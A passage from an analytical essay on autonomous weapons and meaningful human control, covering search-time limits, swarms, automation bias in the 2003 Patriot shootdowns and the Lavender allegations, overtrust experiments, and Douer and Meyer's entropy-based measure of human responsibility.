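The finished document would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It would state the legal obligations, the commander's goals and accepted risks, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records investigators will need. Deveraux (2026), a monograph on American policy, builds a comparable framework from certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

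Devitt also borrows from medicine the principle that consent must be informed. If someone gave a commander only the facts that favoured a launch, her signature would not make her morally responsible for the result. A directive for the radar-hunting munition could show whether the officer knew about the weather station when she signed.

However, Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, although they have been of some use for dementia patients and for elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Illness changes quickly, and conversations held in advance rarely cover what happens. Planning ahead is probably harder in war, because the enemy is trying to upset the plan.

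Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't depart from what they authorised. But following the plan is good only while the plan fits the circumstances. Unlike a doctor reading a patient's directive, a munition cannot notice when it no longer fits. Devitt also argues only that an autonomous weapon ought to have a directive if using it is justified at all, and she leaves open which uses are justified.

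### When the situation changes after launch

The user's information starts to go out of date as soon as the weapon is launched. A road crew may start up a bulldozer, or a tank crew may wave a white flag at a weapon that has no camera. Wood replies that every weapon has this problem. Circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters knows that civilians might be inside. In Wood's view, people control the processes they start even though they never fully control the outcomes. Wood accepts that longer times and distances call for more extensive precautions, but denies that time and distance alone remove control.

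The comparison with a bullet is weaker when a weapon searches for hours, because the search area can change after launch. Suppose bulldozers start work at random in the area, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one starts within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). In an area four times as large, with the same density of building work, the chance is 1 − e^(−4*t*/10).

| Length of search | Original area | Area four times as large |
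|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Two hours | 18% | 55% |
| 24 hours | 91% | Over 99.9% |

If bulldozers start work a tenth as often at night, the two-hour figure for the original area falls to 2%, so Wood's precaution is a good one. But it helps only until dawn, and a weapon that can search for 24 hours will still be flying then. His reply weakens once a weapon can search for longer than the facts used to set its limits stay true. Those facts might hold for a day in a closed stretch of sea, but only for a few minutes on a road full of refugees. Boulanin and colleagues likewise say that the permissible time and area depend on the weapon and its location, and they report the ICRC's serious doubts about long periods and large areas.

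The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. During a two-hour search, the officer may well hear that refugees have entered the area, but without a data link she can do nothing about it. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from then on. On that view, her attack is still under way when she hears about the refugees.

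Wood could answer that enemy jamming may make a link impossible, leaving tight limits as the only precaution. That answer is fair if the officer had no choice, but poor if the officer could have used a munition with a working link.

### When the limits are wide

If the soldier extended her search from grid square D-14 to a whole province, and from armoured vehicles to any vehicle that might carry weapons, each strike would still match what she willed. But she could no longer say anything useful about a particular strike, such as whether the vehicle would be in a field or outside a clinic. If she willed the destruction of "the enemy", her intention would cover even more strikes, and she would know even less about each one. So a general intention isn't enough for control, and Wood has to rely on his requirement of reasonable foresight. He says that responsible use demands narrow limits of time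 and place, but he doesn't specify how narrow.

A single judgement before launch can cover every possible strike only if the user has good reason to expect that anything matching the target profile, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search, would be lawful to hit. Proportionality makes this condition hard to meet. Ten identical tanks may all be military objectives, but attacking the one parked beside a hospital could still be unlawful.

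A search for warships in open ocean can pass this test even over a large area, but a search for delivery vans that might contain ammunition would fail it within minutes on a single street, because civilians drive the same vans. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about target profiles that fit both military and civilian objects, unless the user can reliably keep all the civilian ones out of the area.

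Profiles of people are harder still, because a fighter who surrenders becomes protected at once. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary critical of autonomous weapons, stresses that machines cannot understand human contexts. Wood's method works best where the user can make such understanding unnecessary, which is rarely possible around people.

### When many weapons act together

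Wood's main examples involve one weapon at a time, but an army might launch fifty anti-tank drones together. Some of his limits would still hold, since fifty drones with a range of five miles can't reach the distant city either. Others would not, because fifty grenades might bring down a building that one couldn't. All fifty drones might also converge on a single tank next to a house, even though the user had judged the harm from only one explosion.

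Testing gets harder too, because the number of pairs of drones that might affect each other rises from 45 in a swarm of ten to 1,225 in a swarm of fifty, not counting larger groups. Devitt suggests breaking down a swarm's decisions in advance and running it through many fast simulations, so that commanders can see how much the results vary. But she accepts that a directive may not fully account for emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from the interaction of many parts.

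Supervision is no easy substitute. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

*N*<sub>humans</sub> = *N*<sub>vehicles</sub> + *N*<sub>payloads</sub> + 1

Fifty drones with one payload each would need 101 people: one for each drone, one for each payload, and a safety officer. An army that wanted a swarm to save manpower would be unlikely to provide them, so limits set before launch may be its main control.

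Wood's best reply would be that the user can limit the swarm as if it were a single weapon, by giving each drone its own area, capping the number of explosions in any one place, and preventing the drones from passing targets to one another. Fifty drones in separate areas are much like fifty separate weapons. The reply is weaker if the drones share targets or adjust to one another's strikes. It is weakest against an enemy swarm, because an army can test its own drones together before a war but cannot reliably test them against software it has never seen.

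## When a human approves but does not control

A person may approve an attack without controlling it, which casts doubt on the common assumption that a human in the loop guarantees that somebody is responsible. The main psychological reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this bias, errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building because software proposed it makes an error of commission.

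### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

The American Patriot anti-missile system can also fire at aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the crew is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the crew is on the loop and can only stop a shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

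The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and a Patriot missile then destroyed the Tornado.

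The symbol was wrong because engineers had programmed Patriot with very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not reply because its identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about what else was in the sky.

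The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own target. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile but does not state which mode Patriot was in. Hawley implies that it was in automatic mode. So it is uncertain whether the crew authorised the shot or let it go ahead.

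After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the ballistic missile should have been, and the missile killed the pilot.

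The standby rule meant that a person had to act before Patriot could fire, which is all that some definitions of human control require. But the tactical director could not have been judging whether to shoot, because he did not realise that his order would make the system fire.

US Central Command gave a different account of the accident, concluding that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile (Washington Post, 2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. On either account, people at several posts accepted that the jet was a missile. Three people who rely on the same faulty radar track are a much weaker safeguard than three with separate evidence.

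### What the inquiries found about trust

The RAF inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused more on recognising generic threats than on false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force studied Patriot's performance in the war, also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software.

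The Board did not think this design was foolish in itself. It would be needed against a heavy missile attack, and Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly successfully each time. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even very reliable software can produce untrustworthy alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of its total. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000, it would still be right about 99.9% of friendly sorties, but it would raise 41 false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong more than four-fifths of the time.

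Hawley, who led the army's study of crew vigilance after the accidents, thinks training is only part of the problem. A general had asked him how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such weapons. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

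Hawley's diagnosis is persuasive partly because he made it before the accidents. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the army about automated air defence, and one of the investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. After the accidents, the army taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that it did not substantially lengthen their training, and that similar errors still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script.

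### Lavender

The Patriot crews were defending themselves or others against what they thought was an incoming missile. By contrast, a person who approves targets recommended by software for a planned attack faces no immediate threat from those targets.

The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man, and the army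 knew from a sample that Lavender had wrongly marked about 10% of the people on its lists.

The Israeli military denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

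Both sides accept that the system exists and that people approved the targets, but they disagree about what Lavender produced and how much checking followed. Kahn and colleagues take a position between them. They describe Lavender as AI that generated targeting recommendations, but they think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They read later reporting as showing that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. They make this judgement briefly in a footnote, and it doesn't settle what individual officers did.

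If the allegations are true, the approvals could correct almost none of the software's errors. An officer who checks only that the target is male will catch women marked by mistake, but not men. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were on the list wrongly, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, the officers may have had enough time, and the main decision was the commanders' choice of how certain a match had to be. Even with a longer review, an officer who carefully applies a lax standard will approve many of the wrong people.

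### Maven and the war against Iran

In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven before the war needed about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They say US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran, which gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They also say such software played a key part in attacks on thousands of targets in a short time.

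These claims describe speed and don't show how carefully anyone examined the targets. Suppose a headquarters approves 1,000 targets in a day. If one officer at a time reviews them around the clock, each target gets about 86 seconds on average. If fifty officers are always at work, each target can get 72 minutes. The number of targets is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether approval was a formality. Anyone alleging that it was would need to know how many people reviewed the recommendations, what evidence they saw and how many recommendations they rejected. Blaming Maven for a particular wrong strike would also require evidence that the error came from Maven rather than from old intelligence or a human planner.

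A person who approves a machine's choice of targets can miss its mistakes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a critique of plans to pair fighter pilots with drones, describes a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets in the middle of a fight and overlooks a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as an enemy. Experiments are needed to test whether people really defer to machines this readily.

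### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people defer to a robot in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian site. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this twelve times.

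The robot's advice was random. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. They never learned which answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, who met the robot in person or as a life-sized projection. The second had 423 Americans, who took part online.

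| | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants also changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of disagreements with the robot in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

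Uncertainty explains these results better than time pressure, since participants were under none when they made their decisions. The undergraduates who gave way had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Their memory was faint and the robot seemed competent, so it wasn't absurd to defer, but they had no way to discover that it was guessing. One encouraging result was that people were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

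The experiment cannot show how often a trained crew would defer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat it with people who have relevant expertise. A real targeting officer could look at more evidence, ask a colleague, and learn over months where the software tends to fail. But learning requires feedback, and after a strike on a building, people may not find out who was inside for weeks, or may never find out.

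People may also trust a machine on some questions and not on others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often refused to credit a robot with moral understanding even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The reasons participants wrote down may differ from what influenced them. The finding is also only limited reassurance about targeting software, which usually presents its output as fact. Someone who would reject a computer's opinion on whether a killing is justified may still accept its identification of a man in a photograph as a militant.

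### Nine countries and one military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right.

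Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the much higher ones from the drone experiment, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and participants had no reason to switch. The adviser probably disagreed in about half the rounds, so participants gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. Changing an answer is also not necessarily automation bias, since the advice was often right.

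People who knew least about artificial intelligence had a 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge made people overconfident in the algorithm. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators defer to algorithms more.

Horowitz and Kahn's later study with Samotin gives a reason to expect soldiers to do this identification task differently from the public. The two had earlier argued that there was no such reason and that a public sample was therefore suitable. The later study ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the summary statistics, the cadets changed 14% of their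 answers and the public 23%, while a separate comparison in the same paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%. In that separate comparison, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education makes officers better judges of when to rely on a machine, though they accept that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer, and in the nine-country experiment those who did well in practice were generally less likely to switch. The groups also differed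 in nationality and sex, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

Cadets also differ from a trained weapons crew. They had no comrades to protect, no commander expecting results and no experience with the adviser. The Patriot crews had far more training on their system than the cadets had on theirs, and they had learned to trust it. Training can evidently make people more or less inclined to trust a system, so it isn't enough to know that an operator is "trained".

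Overruling the machine is not always safer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This failing, the opposite of trusting a machine too much, is called algorithm aversion. If that account is right, the crew had real influence over the outcome. They could have prevented the deaths by accepting what the system showed them, whereas the Patriot crew could have prevented deaths only by doubting their own system.

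### The moral crumple zone

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an accident with an automated system often falls on a human operator who had only limited control over the system's behaviour. The term refers to the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the human nearest to it.

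One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of an indicator light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame still went to the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them with little practice.

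The F/A-18 case fits this pattern fairly well. An army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The reprimand would have punished one man for a few seconds of inaction, while in Hawley's account the people who had combined automatic mode with standby launchers faced nothing comparable.

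The nearest human does not always absorb the blame, as the Tornado case shows. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the crew that shot down the jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The RAF inquiry attributed the loss to software criteria, rules of engagement, training, communications, airspace planning and the Tornado's own equipment. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 2004 that, as in most aircraft accidents, "no single cause was to blame". An inquiry can also make the opposite mistake to blaming the nearest human, and list so many contributory factors that nobody has to answer for any of them.

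Elish's argument is strongest as a warning about how institutions assign blame. It doesn't establish that operators are innocent whenever a machine was involved.

### What the operator could have refused

One reply is that a person who approves a strike keeps some responsibility for it if she could have refused and had reason to, however strongly the software influenced her. Automation bias makes people more likely to defer to software but doesn't force them to, and even in the drone experiment people kept their own judgment in a third or more of disagreements.

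How much responsibility a person bears for approving an attack depends on what refusing would have involved. The operators who shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, which would probably have saved two lives. But they had a minute to decide, their display showed a missile coming at them, and they had no sign that the display was wrong. If the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. It would be harsh to blame them for not taking that risk.

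An officer who approved names under the conditions that +972 Magazine's sources describe would have a much weaker claim to the same excuse. The pace of work, not an incoming missile, limited him to 20 seconds. If he knew that one name in ten was wrong and that his check could not find it, he knew enough to ask for more time or more evidence. His superiors might have ignored him or replaced him with someone quicker, and his refusal would then have achieved less, but he would not have taken part in the killing. Orders and fear of punishment may reduce his blame further, but they don't remove it unless he had no real choice.

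An operator who defers may be at fault even if most people would have done the same, depending on why they would have. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on some roads, and a driver who does so is still at fault, because keeping to the limit is easy. But if most operators fail even when they are trying hard, the task is probably more than anyone can reasonably demand of them. Hawley thinks that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is often such a task.

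### Who answers for the conditions of approval

Whoever designs the approval process can also be responsible for its errors if they know its failure rate is high. Suppose an army slips 100 wrong targets into an exercise and its officers reject only 40. Their commander then knows that about 60 in every 100 errors will probably get through in a real operation, though she can't predict which officer will approve which wrong target. If she changes nothing, she has accepted that risk. This is a sound basis for holding her responsible, even though she never saw the target and even if no officer was careless. Whether she is also criminally liable depends on the law of command responsibility.

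The decisions that mattered most in the Tornado case were of this kind. Different people approved identification criteria far broader than the threat from Iraq, sent a battery to war without its communications equipment, and trained its crew to fire early. Since Hawley had raised the general problem eleven years earlier, the army could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. But that doesn't show which officer was to blame, because each may have assumed that the others had dealt with the risk.

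Commanders can also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. A battalion commander who receives Patriot with its criteria already set, and doesn't know how broad they are, has little more control over them than the crew. Anyone asking who could have changed the conditions then has to look further up, to the people who wrote the criteria and accepted the system. Careless operators remain responsible even when those people are also to blame, because operators who expected their superiors to take all the blame would have less reason to check anything.

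After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory recommended returning to effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise the job requires, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training to make it possible. For software that recommends targets, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning, a task quite different from targeting.

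An army could test whether its officers' approval is an effective check by recording how often they reject the software's recommendations. If they approve thousands and reject none, either the software is almost perfect or the approval is a formality. The army could find out which by having a separate team investigate a sample of the targets without seeing the software's recommendations.

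## Measuring how much the human contributes

An army that records how often its officers overrule their targeting software can estimate how much the officers contribute to the result. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a formula for this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* and apply it to weapons. They aim to measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral responsibility and from the duties of a role.

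### The formula

The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits, because a guess of heads is nearly always right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values *z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), the entropy is:

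H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*z*)

Suppose *Z* is whether a weapon fires at an object it has detected. Someone who knew what the machine had sensed and recommended could predict *Z* better, though perhaps not perfectly. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human and divide it by the total uncertainty to get the human's share:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*/*Y*<sub>1</sub>…*Y*<sub>m</sub>, *Y*<sub>a</sub>, *Y*<sub>s</sub>) ÷ H(*Z*)

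The slash inside the brackets means "given". *Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y*<sub>m</sub> are the machine's sensor readings, *Y*<sub>a</sub> is its analysis of them and *Y*<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. If the operator makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(*X*/*Y*) ÷ H(*X*), where *Y* is the machine's classification of the object and *X* is the operator's choice to engage or abort.

Suppose a system recommends firing half the time, and the operator reverses 5% of its recommendations to fire and 5% of its recommendations not to fire. The weapon still fires half the time, so the total entropy is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the only uncertainty left is whether the operator reversed it. That is as uncertain as a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, so the remaining entropy is about 0.29 bits, and the operator's share is about 29% of the total.

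| Recommendations reversed | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share is much larger than the proportion of decisions the operator changed, because even a few unpredictable reversals make the outcome much harder to predict. In the last row, an operator who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the result. The formula measures how unpredictable the operator makes the outcome, which usually, but not always, reflects how much the operator influences it.

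### What the model predicts for a weapon

In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the operator and the machine each observe a different property of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. Neither property is enough to determine whether the object is a target. Each observer's sensitivity is the difference between its average readings for targets and for other objects, measured in standard deviations. The calculation assumes a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities.

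Such an operator relies more on the machine when it is better. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. If they are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are good. It rises to between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator already sees.

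The operator's share rises again when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious errors are. With a machine three times as sensitive, the share is under 10% if the operator and machine use similar thresholds for firing, but 40% to 50% if their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who is much more worried about hitting civilians than the designers were has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

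Douer and Meyer also find that operators in the loop and on the loop can have the same causal share. In their model both can engage or abort, and the only difference is that an operator in the loop must act to start the attack, while one on the loop must act to stop it. This supports assessing autonomy and responsibility separately, because the weapon's autonomy level can change without changing the operator's share. But the model ignores time, and an operator who runs out of time prevents an attack that needs approval and allows one that proceeds unless vetoed.

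### Testing the predictions on students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students doing a simulated factory inspection. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether the item it represented was defective, though good and defective items overlapped in length. A red or green square showed how a classification system had judged the item. Each student did 100 trials with each of two systems and learned after every trial whether their answer was right.

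In the first experiment, half of the 60 students saw lengths that overlapped a lot, which made their own judgement poor, and the other half saw lengths that were easier to tell apart. All 30 students in the second experiment saw the harder lengths. They compared a good system with an equally sensitive one that raised many more false alarms to miss fewer defects. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share by applying their formula to the students' actual choices.

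| Student's own judgement | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the measured shares rose and fell with the predicted ones (correlation 0.98), but individual predictions could still be far off. When students with poor judgement used a good system, their share was more than three times what the model predicted. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better in the first experiment by obeying the coloured square every time. Their larger contribution made their decisions worse, so designers should not simply aim for the highest human share.

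These students relied on the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias, possibly because they could look at the rectangle while deciding. Participants in the simulated drone mission had only a faint memory of a photograph.

The students also rated how much they had relied on each system and how much it had helped, on a scale from 1 to 7. Douer and Meyer turned these answers into a score for self-judged responsibility, which correlated at 0.943 with the measured share. In the first experiment, students with poor judgement gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the good system and 4.3 with the poor one. Their opinion of the system influenced these scores more than their measured share did. The answers suggest that people know roughly how much they rely on a machine, but Douer and Meyer didn't ask whether the students would accept blame for its errors.

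### What the share leaves out

An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin to decide whether to fire would be exercising no judgement, yet her share would be 100%, because the machine's output would not help predict the result. The formula also leaves out the stakes of each decision, so an operator who reverses 1% of recommendations has a share of about 8% whether those reversals spare empty trucks or full buses.

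A commander who set the rules may not appear in the calculation. If she told the software to recommend a strike only above a certain confidence level, the formula counts the effect of her order as part of the machine's contribution. Adding her as another human variable would not help if the order stayed the same throughout, because a constant adds no uncertainty. Likewise, the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition without a data link has no share in its choice between objects, although she chose the area, the hours and the target profile. Douer and Meyer plausibly assume that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility for outcomes, but a share of zero for the operator doesn't show that nobody had such responsibility.

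The result also depends on which cases the army counts. Suppose officers review only the buildings that software recommends bombing, and reject 1% of them. If the army leaves out the buildings the software passed over, the recommendation is the same in every case, so it doesn't help predict which buildings the officers reject. The simplified formula then gives the officers a share of 100%. If the software passed over as many buildings as it recommended, and the army included them, the share would be about 4%. An army could therefore make its officers appear more in control by leaving those buildings out.

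The model assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, so it works badly for a crew that is learning or getting tired. Douer and Meyer accept this and suggest recalculating the share at different times.

### Judging one past decision

An inquiry usually has to judge a single event, but entropy depends on probabilities and cannot be calculated from one event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other scores how reasonable the human's action was, given what was known at the time.

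Douer and Meyer's numerical example also works for a weapon. Suppose one object in five is a target, and the machine classifies an object as a target. Based on that classification alone, the probability that the object is a target would be 72%. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it would be only 1%. Combining both sources correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's figure than to the machine's. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information.

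She holds fire, and the object turns out to be a target. Her decision still scores 100% for reasonableness because, at a probability of 8%, holding fire had a much higher expected value than firing. She contributed most of the information behind a decision that turned out badly, but she made no mistake. The reasonableness score is useful for an inquiry because the original formula cannot separate contribution from fault.

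The reasonableness score, however, depends on the units in which the analyst expresses harms and benefits, because it is *e*<sup>*U*(chosen)</sup> ÷ *e*<sup>*U*(best)</sup>, where *U* is the expected value of an action. In the example, firing would have scored almost 0%. If the analyst divided all the values by 100, firing would score about 85%, although the decision would be the same. The analyst also has to put a number on a civilian's death relative to a missed target, and people who disagree about whether a strike was justified will often disagree about that number.

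### How people assign blame

People may blame an operator whose calculated share of responsibility is zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where sensors alert the control room when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. These alerts are right 99.975% of the time, and checking by hand delays production by 15 minutes. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore always obey the alert, which makes his share zero.

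Douer and colleagues asked five people about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the man bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible. The researchers consider such blame unjustified, but they call the answers anecdotal because they questioned so few people.

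The supervisor had a reasonable point, though, because in the story the operator could have called the shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation compared only obeying the alert and climbing up to look inside the container, so the share of zero may partly reflect which options the researchers included.

In larger studies, people don't simply shift blame from humans to machines as the machines become more autonomous. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment in which Kim and Hinds found that a robot got more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. But this need not reduce the blame people receive. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents held the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon controlled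 the robot, and the manufacturer most responsible for technical faults. They disagreed much more about autonomous systems, but still named the surgeon most often, despite the surgeon's limited part in the decisions.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment that used a military setting and was conducted in the United States, Japan and Germany. On average, participants rated an AI system's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and they held a human-robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans. Many people are evidently willing to blame a machine, but this doesn't show that a machine can deserve blame.

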